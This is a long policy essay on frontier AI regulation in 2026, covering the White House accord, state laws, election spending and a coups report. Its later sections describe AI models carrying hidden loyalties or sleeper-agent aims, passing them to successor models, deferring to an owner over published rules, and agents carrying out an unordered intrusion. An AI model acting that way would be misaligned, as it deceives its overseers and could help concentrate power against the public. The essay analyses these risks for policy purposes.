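If the labs stop competing on speed, today's leaders may stay in front, and rules written for their kind of business could keep newcomers out. Mark Zuckerberg said that labs should police themselves without a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that the rules Amodei proposed would let companies with large legal teams shut out later entrants. All three men have commercial reasons for their positions.

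Whether the rules would entrench the leaders depends on which models they cover. If the 60- to 90-day wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, a lab a few months behind could use the time to catch up. If it applied to every model above a fixed level of capability, that lab would have to wait too, and the leader would keep its advantage. A newcomer could still overtake the leader by finding a better method, but it would have to pay for assessments, tests and evaluators before it had many customers.

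David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves. He argues that large labs can absorb fixed costs that developers of many small, specialised models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is above $65 billion, but 40 percent of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million.

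A law that covered only frontier labs would spare that start-up, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. But safety campaigners do not want to exempt every small model, especially if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. An exemption wide enough to satisfy Sacks might include some of the models that worry these campaigners.

Sacks had made a similar accusation in October 2025, saying that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark was pursuing a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Based on his years of covering companies, he judged that Clark and Amodei believed what they said. He was probably right, but their sincerity doesn't settle the matter, because an executive can honestly believe in a rule that happens to harm his competitors.

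The waiting period would be the greatest burden for a lab whose newest models do much of its research, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic, which proposed the rule, is such a lab. If Anthropic were falling behind, however, a wait would also give it time to recover, as critics on social media suggested. The length of the wait and the definition of a frontier model would therefore be better evidence for judging regulatory capture than the five general principles are.

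Le Pogam's better point is that regulators with the power to block a model could abuse it. Amodei says little about how to restrain them. The suspension of Fable 5 in June had already raised that worry. A law with published criteria, deadlines and appeals would ease it, but a law that merely let an agency block models would make it worse.

### China

Any law Congress passed would bind American labs but not Chinese ones, which Amodei himself says are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. If a lab built two generations of models a year, a 60- to 90-day wait for each could delay the most advanced AI-assisted research by four to six months every year. The actual loss would be smaller, since staff and older models would keep working, but the lead would not last many years if Chinese labs kept progressing at the same speed.

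Amodei wants to protect the lead by other means. InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, reports that he proposes stopping shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres from there, guarding model weights and research secrets, and doing more to prevent distillation. These measures would make it harder for Chinese labs to copy American work. They would not affect models that Chinese labs have already published, which American companies also use.

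How much the gap would shrink depends on how Chinese labs make progress. If they rely on published research and the outputs of leading models, they would slow down when the leaders did. thezvi expects them to rely heavily on these and thinks Amodei understates America's margin. If Chinese researchers can advance the frontier by themselves, an American slowdown would give them time to catch up.

Adding China to the race model increases the number of teams and probably the enmity between them, since two governments preparing for a possible war have more to fear from each other's success than two companies in San Francisco do. That strengthens the case for an agreement but also makes one harder to reach. Amodei supports the incident hotline that the US and China have set up, which can help after an accident but does not limit what either side may train.

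### Are the plans too weak?

Many people who share Amodei's fears think he asks for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the November essay by promoting a bill he has written with Senator Bernie Sanders. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

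thezvi supports most of the five principles but doubts that they would have much force. Major labs already test their models, and a required test changes little unless somebody can act on a bad result. A lab that wanted to could also write a risk report that met the letter of the law and revealed little. Anthropic itself, he notes, wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy for its own decisions. The power to block a model would be a real constraint, so much depends on who holds it and what evidence would oblige them to use it.

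Amodei objects to a complete pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi answers that Amodei asserts the third reason without arguing for it, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. His answer would separate his worry about China from his confidence in the technology. If he would still refuse, a treaty with Beijing would not be enough to change his mind.

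A unilateral halt runs into the problem that Anthropic described in February. A ban on all the American labs would address the rivalry among them but leave Chinese labs free to continue, and a worldwide ban would need inspections that no government has yet accepted. But these difficulties don't make a weaker plan sufficient. If the next generation of models cannot be controlled, a 90-day wait only postpones the problem unless researchers solve it in that time.

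None of these ideas has become law. In a post about the November essay in the newsletter *AI*, Parekh (2026) points out that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a bill. But in September Trump dismissed the idea of pacing, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

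## The White House accord and the state laws: the labs' influence on their own rules

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, he and five other executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising that their companies would check their own models. President Trump also signed it and called it "morally binding". "Super Intelligence" is the term he has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord fits on one page and creates no legal duties. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that do, and the labs have tried to shape those laws too.

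The other executives were Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord therefore does not cover companies that own about 30 percent of the world's AI compute.

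### What the accord asks for

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's text, which asks each company for four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop it from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
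3. An outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord's best feature is that it covers training. A promise limited to released products would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

Under the accord, the auditor checks only whether the controls "are operating as intended". If a lab designs its monitoring to review 1 percent of its agents' logs, and the monitoring does exactly that, an auditor could truthfully give the lab a clean report even if the other 99 percent contained an attack. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence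 safety accord* (2026).

The audit reports go to the company's own board committee. The accord does not require anyone to publish them or send them to the government, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board-level safety committees. At Meta and SpaceX the committee would apparently be new, but its members would owe their seats to a founder who controls most of the votes.

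The accord doesn't specify what happens to a company that breaks it. A broken promise could still matter in court, since regulators can treat false public claims as deception, and California's suit against OpenAI already accuses the company of misleading the public. But the promises are so vague that a breach would be hard to prove. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* is more favorable to the idea, pointing out that banks and public companies also rely on independent audits and that detailed technical rules could quickly go out of date. Those audits operate within a system of law, though, and a bank that fails one must answer to a supervisor.

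At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, each signatory agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may start work a month before they have a minimum standard to audit against. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

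In June, Trump ordered a separate arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before release. It too is voluntary, and its terms were still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked him to publish them. Without the terms, outsiders can't tell what officials look for or what they do if they find it. In October, Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026).

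### Laws that bind the labs

| Rule | What it asks of a lab | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Labs' public positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody | None | Five lab leaders and Nvidia's chief executive signed |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Anthropic backed it; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead |
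| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026 | Nothing compulsory; they regulate auditors | Government Operations Agency | None for a lab that skips an audit | OpenAI backed both |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the version the governor signed |
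| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Document models; for the most capable, also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the accompanying code of practice; Meta refused |

The American fines are very small compared with the labs' revenue. At its August rate, Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes. In the earlier example of a lab deciding whether to pause a risky test, a $1 million fine for every accident would raise the average saving from pausing by only $100,000, to $1.1 million. Pausing would still cost $2 million, so the lab would run the test. A fine of 3 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue would be almost $2 billion, easily enough to change the decision. The Commission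 can also restrict a model or order it off the European market.

SB 53 relies more on disclosure than on fines, and its definition of a critical incident is narrow. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Hugging Face intrusion probably would not count. Even if it did, the law would require the developer to tell the state but not to warn the victim.

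New York's law lost much of its force before and after it reached the governor. The version the legislature first passed also required developers to ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. That version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After companies lobbied for changes, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated lower fines and a text much closer to California's, and some labs supported this weaker law.

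California's new acts provide for qualified auditors but do not require any frontier lab to hire one. From 2029, only registered auditors may assess whether a company's controls meet state law, and an auditor can seek an additional state credential. By contrast, another law that Newsom signed in September requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

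A lab has a reason to volunteer for an audit, because it can help reduce the lab's liability for harm. That could also tempt the lab to choose a lenient auditor. AB 1405 forbids auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or taking a job where a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The rule will be awkward to apply. METR relied on free OpenAI credits for its Hugging Face investigation and used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. An auditor paid by a lab would have a stronger financial tie to it.

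The voluntary stage may not last. Nine days after signing the acts, Newsom ordered officials to meet some deadlines about a year early and asked experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Possible measures in his order include auditors inside frontier labs and a "kill switch" that the government can verify.

### Can Washington override the states?

A federal statute can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no such statute for frontier AI, so the state laws stand. Senators rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 votes to 1 in 2025.

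The Trump administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to sue states over those laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March the White House asked Congress to act, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

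Legal pressure can change a law without a court ruling. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May, before any judge had ruled on the challenge, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on notices. Colorado's politicians had their own doubts about the original law, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason for the change.

A draft bill in Congress, published in June by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In return, labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to admit licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million per violation per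 day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, far more than the penalties in either state law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected to the freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. GPT-4 was still the leading model three years before he spoke.

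The same two members later introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding to developers' obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan is now rewriting it so that federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws still apply. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A minimum is hard to apply when each law is stricter in a different way. If federal law required two audits a year, and a state required one but let its regulator block a release, a court would have to decide which law protected people more.

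Large technology companies have lobbied for a single national standard. Their trade associations argue that 50 sets of state rules would be costly, especially for small firms, and that some state requirements contradict one another. That complaint is fair for AI products in general but weaker against SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

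### Where the election money went

Two networks of political committees fought over AI rules in the 2026 midterm elections. Both used super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future wants one light federal standard and gets much of its money from Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Its affiliate, Public First Action, had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which reviewed federal filings.

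The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

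Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and by late October had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

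The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores still lost. But OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future a further $25 million, and another of its large donors later said he would not give again.

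In November, Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original law. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so neither network deserves much credit or blame for any single result.

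Musk spent at least $445 million, far more than both networks together. Roughly $224 million of that supported Republicans in Texas, where they lost nearly every statewide race. His political interests extend well beyond AI, but he also owns a frontier lab. Meta set up its own super PAC partly to resist state regulation, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

### Whether money becomes power

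Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argued in July 2026 that accumulated capital becomes political power. A lab can afford to seek that power. Anthropic's roughly $40 million for Public First Action was about 0.06 percent of its annualised revenue in August.

The midterms show that this money does not reliably win elections, but it can still affect legislation. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may decide to work on issues other than AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, thinks the spending was meant to intimidate. Blocking a bill also takes much less support than passing one. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 they need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could still veto any bill that passes.

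Companies can also bypass voters. Huang lobbied the administration for months to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and in December 2025 the administration agreed to allow sales to approved customers. That decision affected the race between American and Chinese labs more directly than any congressional election did. It also provoked a bipartisan push for stricter controls, so Nvidia may lose the access it gained.

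The labs do not act as a bloc. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI financed opposite sides of the Bores race, and OpenAI itself backed California's audit laws over the objections of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association. OpenAI also asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A lab gives up little by backing optional audits and more by asking for a mandatory national law, though it can sincerely want such a law and still hope that it replaces stricter state laws. Anthropic's spending on regulation is harder to explain as a way to avoid rules, so critics accuse the company of regulatory capture instead.

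This rivalry limits what any one company can get, but it also means AI money pays for much of both sides of the debate. Candidates who want something neither side favours, such as a ban on superintelligence, have to find funding elsewhere.

Governments can still overrule the labs. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June went against Anthropic's wishes, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware changed OpenAI's plans for its structure. In January, Democrats take over the congressional committees with subpoena power. They and allied groups plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. Some candidates also went against their backers. Byron Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation even though Leading the Future supported him with more than $2 million in advertising in Florida's race for governor.

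### What the public wants

A 2026 Wall Street Journal poll found that 57 percent of respondents favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63 percent favoured a pause. At least 6 percent must therefore have wanted a pause without immediate federal regulation, which is slightly odd because a pause would need either a law or an agreement among the labs. Respondents may have been expressing alarm at the speed of AI more than support for a particular policy.

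Gallup reported in September 2025 that 80 percent of US adults thought the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The question is useful because it includes a trade-off. But it combines AI safety with data security, which people may want for different reasons, and the word "maintain" suggests that adequate rules already exist.

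In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In the same poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. This doesn't show that most voters chose a candidate because of frontier safety, since data centres raise more familiar worries about electricity bills and land. A Marist poll found that 65 percent of registered voters opposed having one built in their area. People can also call an issue important when a pollster asks about it and still put several others ahead of it, and HR NEWS noted just before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

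These polls are good evidence that Americans want more control over AI than the accord provides. They do not show whether people would prefer a state or a federal law, or whether they would accept an audit instead of the pause.

### Countries without a frontier lab

The accord promises a positive future for "the American people and the world", but only Americans helped set its terms. Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned that self-regulation could bring "only minimal safeguards". Australians have good reason to care about these terms after the intrusion into their Medicare portal. Under the accord, the auditor's report on such a failure would go to a committee of directors in the United States.

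At the UN General Assembly in September, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for "a single set of global principles and standards". Britain hosts DeepMind and AISI, but DeepMind's owner is American and AISI cannot forbid a release. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, joined Trump in rejecting any pre-emptive regulation. A government that wants to attract data centres or get new models to its citizens early may not want to be the one that adds conditions.

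Countries outside the United States and China can still apply their own laws on hacking, privacy and consumer protection, but these are difficult to enforce against a company with few local assets. A small country that threatens to ban a model may hurt its own users more than the lab. The EU's market is large enough to make such a threat credible. If running one version of a model is cheaper for a lab than running two, a safeguard added for Europe may also protect people in Kenya or Chile, though their governments had no vote on it. But the lab can instead delay the model's release in Europe or not release it there at all.

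## The AI-enabled coups report and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments, which state and European laws rely on to restrain the labs, can misuse AI too, and a lab that refuses to help may be one of the few obstacles. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the extreme case in Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups*, which explains how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. They think the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier labs. Less than a year later, the Pentagon and Anthropic were disputing whether a company may limit how the armed forces use its model.

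### Why rulers need other people

Ball's point that rulers depend on other people applies even to dictators. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly, and a plot that needs many of them is hard to keep secret. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that the plot stays secret is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and only five people have to know, that chance rises to 95 percent.

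Real plotters choose people they trust, so their odds are better than one in 23,000. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Established democracies rarely have military coups. The report attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too, but an army of machines would have whatever loyalties its makers gave it.

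### The three risk factors

An AI workforce could end up loyal to a single leader without anyone planning a coup. Because a president has lawful authority over the armed forces, designers might build military robots to obey both the president and the law. If the designers never decide which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order. Deciding is difficult because the president and the courts may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis. Scrutiny would probably be weakest in a war or another emergency, when governments are in a hurry.

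A model could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its owner while working for someone else. The head of a lab would be best placed to arrange this. He could replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him and order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would help train its successor and pass the loyalty on, and an army could eventually buy a later model that still had it. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide an aim until they can act on it. Grok's searches for Musk's opinions suggest that a model can defer to its owner even when its published instructions don't tell it to, though users noticed this within days. In 2025 Forethought judged that such deception was still easy to discover and would be very difficult to slip into a major model unnoticed.

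Finally, a small group could keep the strongest systems for itself. The report estimates that one lab could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI system by 2030 if AI became as efficient as the human brain. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as long as a full-time employee, so the lab would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed efficiency, and the AI workers would still have to wait for experiments and factories. But even with a small fraction of that labour, the group could put far more effort into hacking, weapons design or political strategy than any opponent could.

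All three dangers grow when fewer labs are at the frontier and when fewer people inside a lab control its models.

| Risk factor | With few labs at the frontier | With few people in control of a lab |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to a leader | A government's opponents can't easily find a supplier with stricter rules | A few executives decide whom the model obeys |
| Hidden loyalties | Outside auditors lack models good enough to detect them | Nobody is left to notice that someone tampered with the training |
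| Exclusive access | No rival has comparable systems to defend with | Leaders can use abilities that their own staff can't |

Forethought expected both kinds of concentration to increase. Rising costs would force some labs to stop competing, the first lab to automate its research might gain a large lead, and a government might merge the labs into one national project. Inside a lab, safety restrictions like those on Mythos let fewer people use the strongest abilities. A chief executive could exempt himself from them by arguing that they slowed his work.

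The field of leading AI developers has not narrowed as the report warned it might. As of April 2025, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had ever led GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Since then, the overall lead has changed repeatedly, and open-weight models have stayed within months of it. This makes a single dominant lab less likely, but it doesn't show who inside a lab can use an unreleased model, or for what.

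### What the report recommends

The safeguards fall into three groups: rules about what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and ways of giving more people the power to object. Labs would train their models to obey the law and to refuse to insert hidden loyalties. They would also write limits on use into their contracts with governments. Independent auditors would have access to a model's training data and code so they could look for hidden loyalties, and several people would review every change to that code.

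A lab could also record a digital fingerprint of a finished model and check later that nobody had altered it. This would catch tampering after training but not a loyalty built in earlier, so it would not replace an audit.

The report recommends that armies divide command of autonomous weapons among many officers and buy AI from several labs. Whether using several labs makes a coup less likely depends on how much force the coup needs. Suppose each lab has an independent 5 percent chance of supplying systems with an undetected hidden loyalty. An army with one supplier has a 5 percent chance of being entirely compromised. If it splits its orders equally among three, the chance that at least two are compromised is only 0.7 percent, but the chance that at least one is rises to 14 percent. Using three suppliers is therefore much safer if a plotter needs most of the army, but more dangerous if a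 third of it is enough because the rest would stand aside.

A leader determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought answers that many plotters would never begin without an easy opportunity. It also argues that powerful people should want the safeguards now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to take over.

### A coup and a slower loss of influence

In a later interview, Hadshar described a slower danger, in which most people lose their influence without anyone seizing power. A coup usually involves an illegal order that a soldier, a judge or a well-trained model can refuse, but this slower process may consist entirely of lawful decisions by companies and officials, none of which looks worth resisting.

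In the coups report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar share Ball's worry about a state that can live on taxes from AI. They compare it to governments with oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Cheap AI labour would also let officials fully use powers that they now lack the staff to exercise. For example, a tax agency that can now audit only one return in 200 could use AI to audit every return and then prosecute only the government's opponents, without any change in the law.

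Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power one at a time fall between the two cases. Each step may be legal, but the last one can be an executive coup.

Training a model to refuse illegal orders would do little against the slow version. Measures that keep people economically and politically necessary, such as wider ownership or limits on surveillance, would help more. The slow version is also harder to test, because no single event has to happen for it to be true. Falling wages and a shrinking share of tax revenue from ordinary people would be evidence for it, though both can have other causes.

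### Which steps are possible now

Forethought acknowledges that all three risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than the models of 2025. It focuses on systems that outperform top human experts at the skills needed to take power, and considers it plausible that these will exist within five to ten years. It calls the risk of a seizure of power "alarmingly high" but supports this claim mainly with reasoning and hypothetical scenarios, since no such coup has happened.

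Some of the conditions for an AI-enabled coup have arrived sooner than others. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can work together on a break-in that no person ordered. But they left extensive records, and the company discovered them. A coup by hacking would require taking over many military systems at once and holding them while trained defenders tried to retake them. Armies still consist mostly of people, so nobody could take over a country by controlling its military robots.

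Rival labs with comparable models could help defend military networks or examine a suspect model for hidden loyalties. Courts could declare an order illegal, but they depend on officials to enforce their judgments, so replacing those officials with obedient machines would weaken the courts too. Commanders could disconnect a system they no longer trusted. The authorities could cut off electricity to a rebellious chief executive's data centres if they realised in time what he was doing.

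The report's least convincing scenario has a lab secretly building its own army of drones. The lab would need factories, materials and probably suppliers, and all of them would have to go unnoticed. Military systems that put a president's orders above the law are a more realistic worry, because a government could buy them openly and they would need to be only reliable, not superhuman.

### The danger of spreading the capability

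Giving more people access to AI could reduce the danger of exclusive access, but an ability that helps a parliament defend itself may also help terrorists or a hostile state. Forethought therefore recommends different levels of access for different abilities. It says the public should usually get help with strategy and general intellectual work, while tools for designing weapons should stay restricted, with several parts of government overseeing them. It recommends giving hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems, which is close to what Anthropic did with Mythos.

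A national AI project raises the same problem. Merging the labs could end the race between them and make their models harder to steal. But it would also leave nobody outside the project with the skill to check it, and give anyone who captured the project the best AI systems in the country. The report recommends against such a merger unless other dangers make it necessary.

### What 272 experts thought

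Coups are one of many AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to compare 24 AI risks. The 12 percent estimate of catastrophe that Axios reported comes from this survey. Using the Delphi method, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers over three rounds. They rated how severe each harm would probably be between late 2025 and late 2030, both if current practices continued and if organisations adopted practical precautions.

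Power centralisation ranked fourth among the most severe risks if current practices continued, behind dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, and just ahead of false information. Power centralisation was also one of five risks that the experts gave more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions.

The exact order means little. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers tied for first, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. The categories also overlap. A coup might use dangerous capabilities that a lab had rushed to build ahead of its competitors, so it could count towards several of the 24 risks. Dividing the categories differently would change the ranking. Power centralisation is also a broad label, so someone worried about monopolies and someone worried about dictators might both rate it highly.

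The definition of a catastrophe included civilisation-scale damage to democracy, as well as thresholds for deaths and financial losses. Saeri and colleagues admit that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that their percentages summarise expert belief, not measured frequencies. The panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 70 percent. They aren't independent, but a result that high suggests treating the individual percentages with caution.

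The survey is better evidence that many specialists take concentrated power seriously than that a coup is likely. The panel also thought users and the wider public were most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers and governments had most responsibility for reducing them. That fits the external-cost argument, though the panel was giving its opinion about who is exposed and did not measure harm.

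### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed public account of what followed, drawing on emails, memos and sworn statements. The court ruled in Anthropic's favour, but most of the facts below were undisputed.

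The terms for military users allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive hacking, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits depended on the Pentagon's compliance, because Anthropic could not see its requests or switch off a model once it was in use.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a phone's location, a photograph and a shopping record may each reveal little, but a model could combine millions of such records into a file on every citizen.

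On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

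The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

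Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. His under secretary for research, Emil Michael, had just described Anthropic in an official memo as an unacceptable threat, but on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

### Two laws and two rulings

The department had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington. It won the first and lost the second. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the outcomes differed because the law at issue in California applies only if the supplier has a bad motive, while the majority in Washington found that the other law has no such requirement.

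| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Early order | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Declined to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on 27 August | For the department, 2–1, on 25 September |
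| Practical result | No general ban across the federal government | The department may remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. By the time Lin ruled, the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

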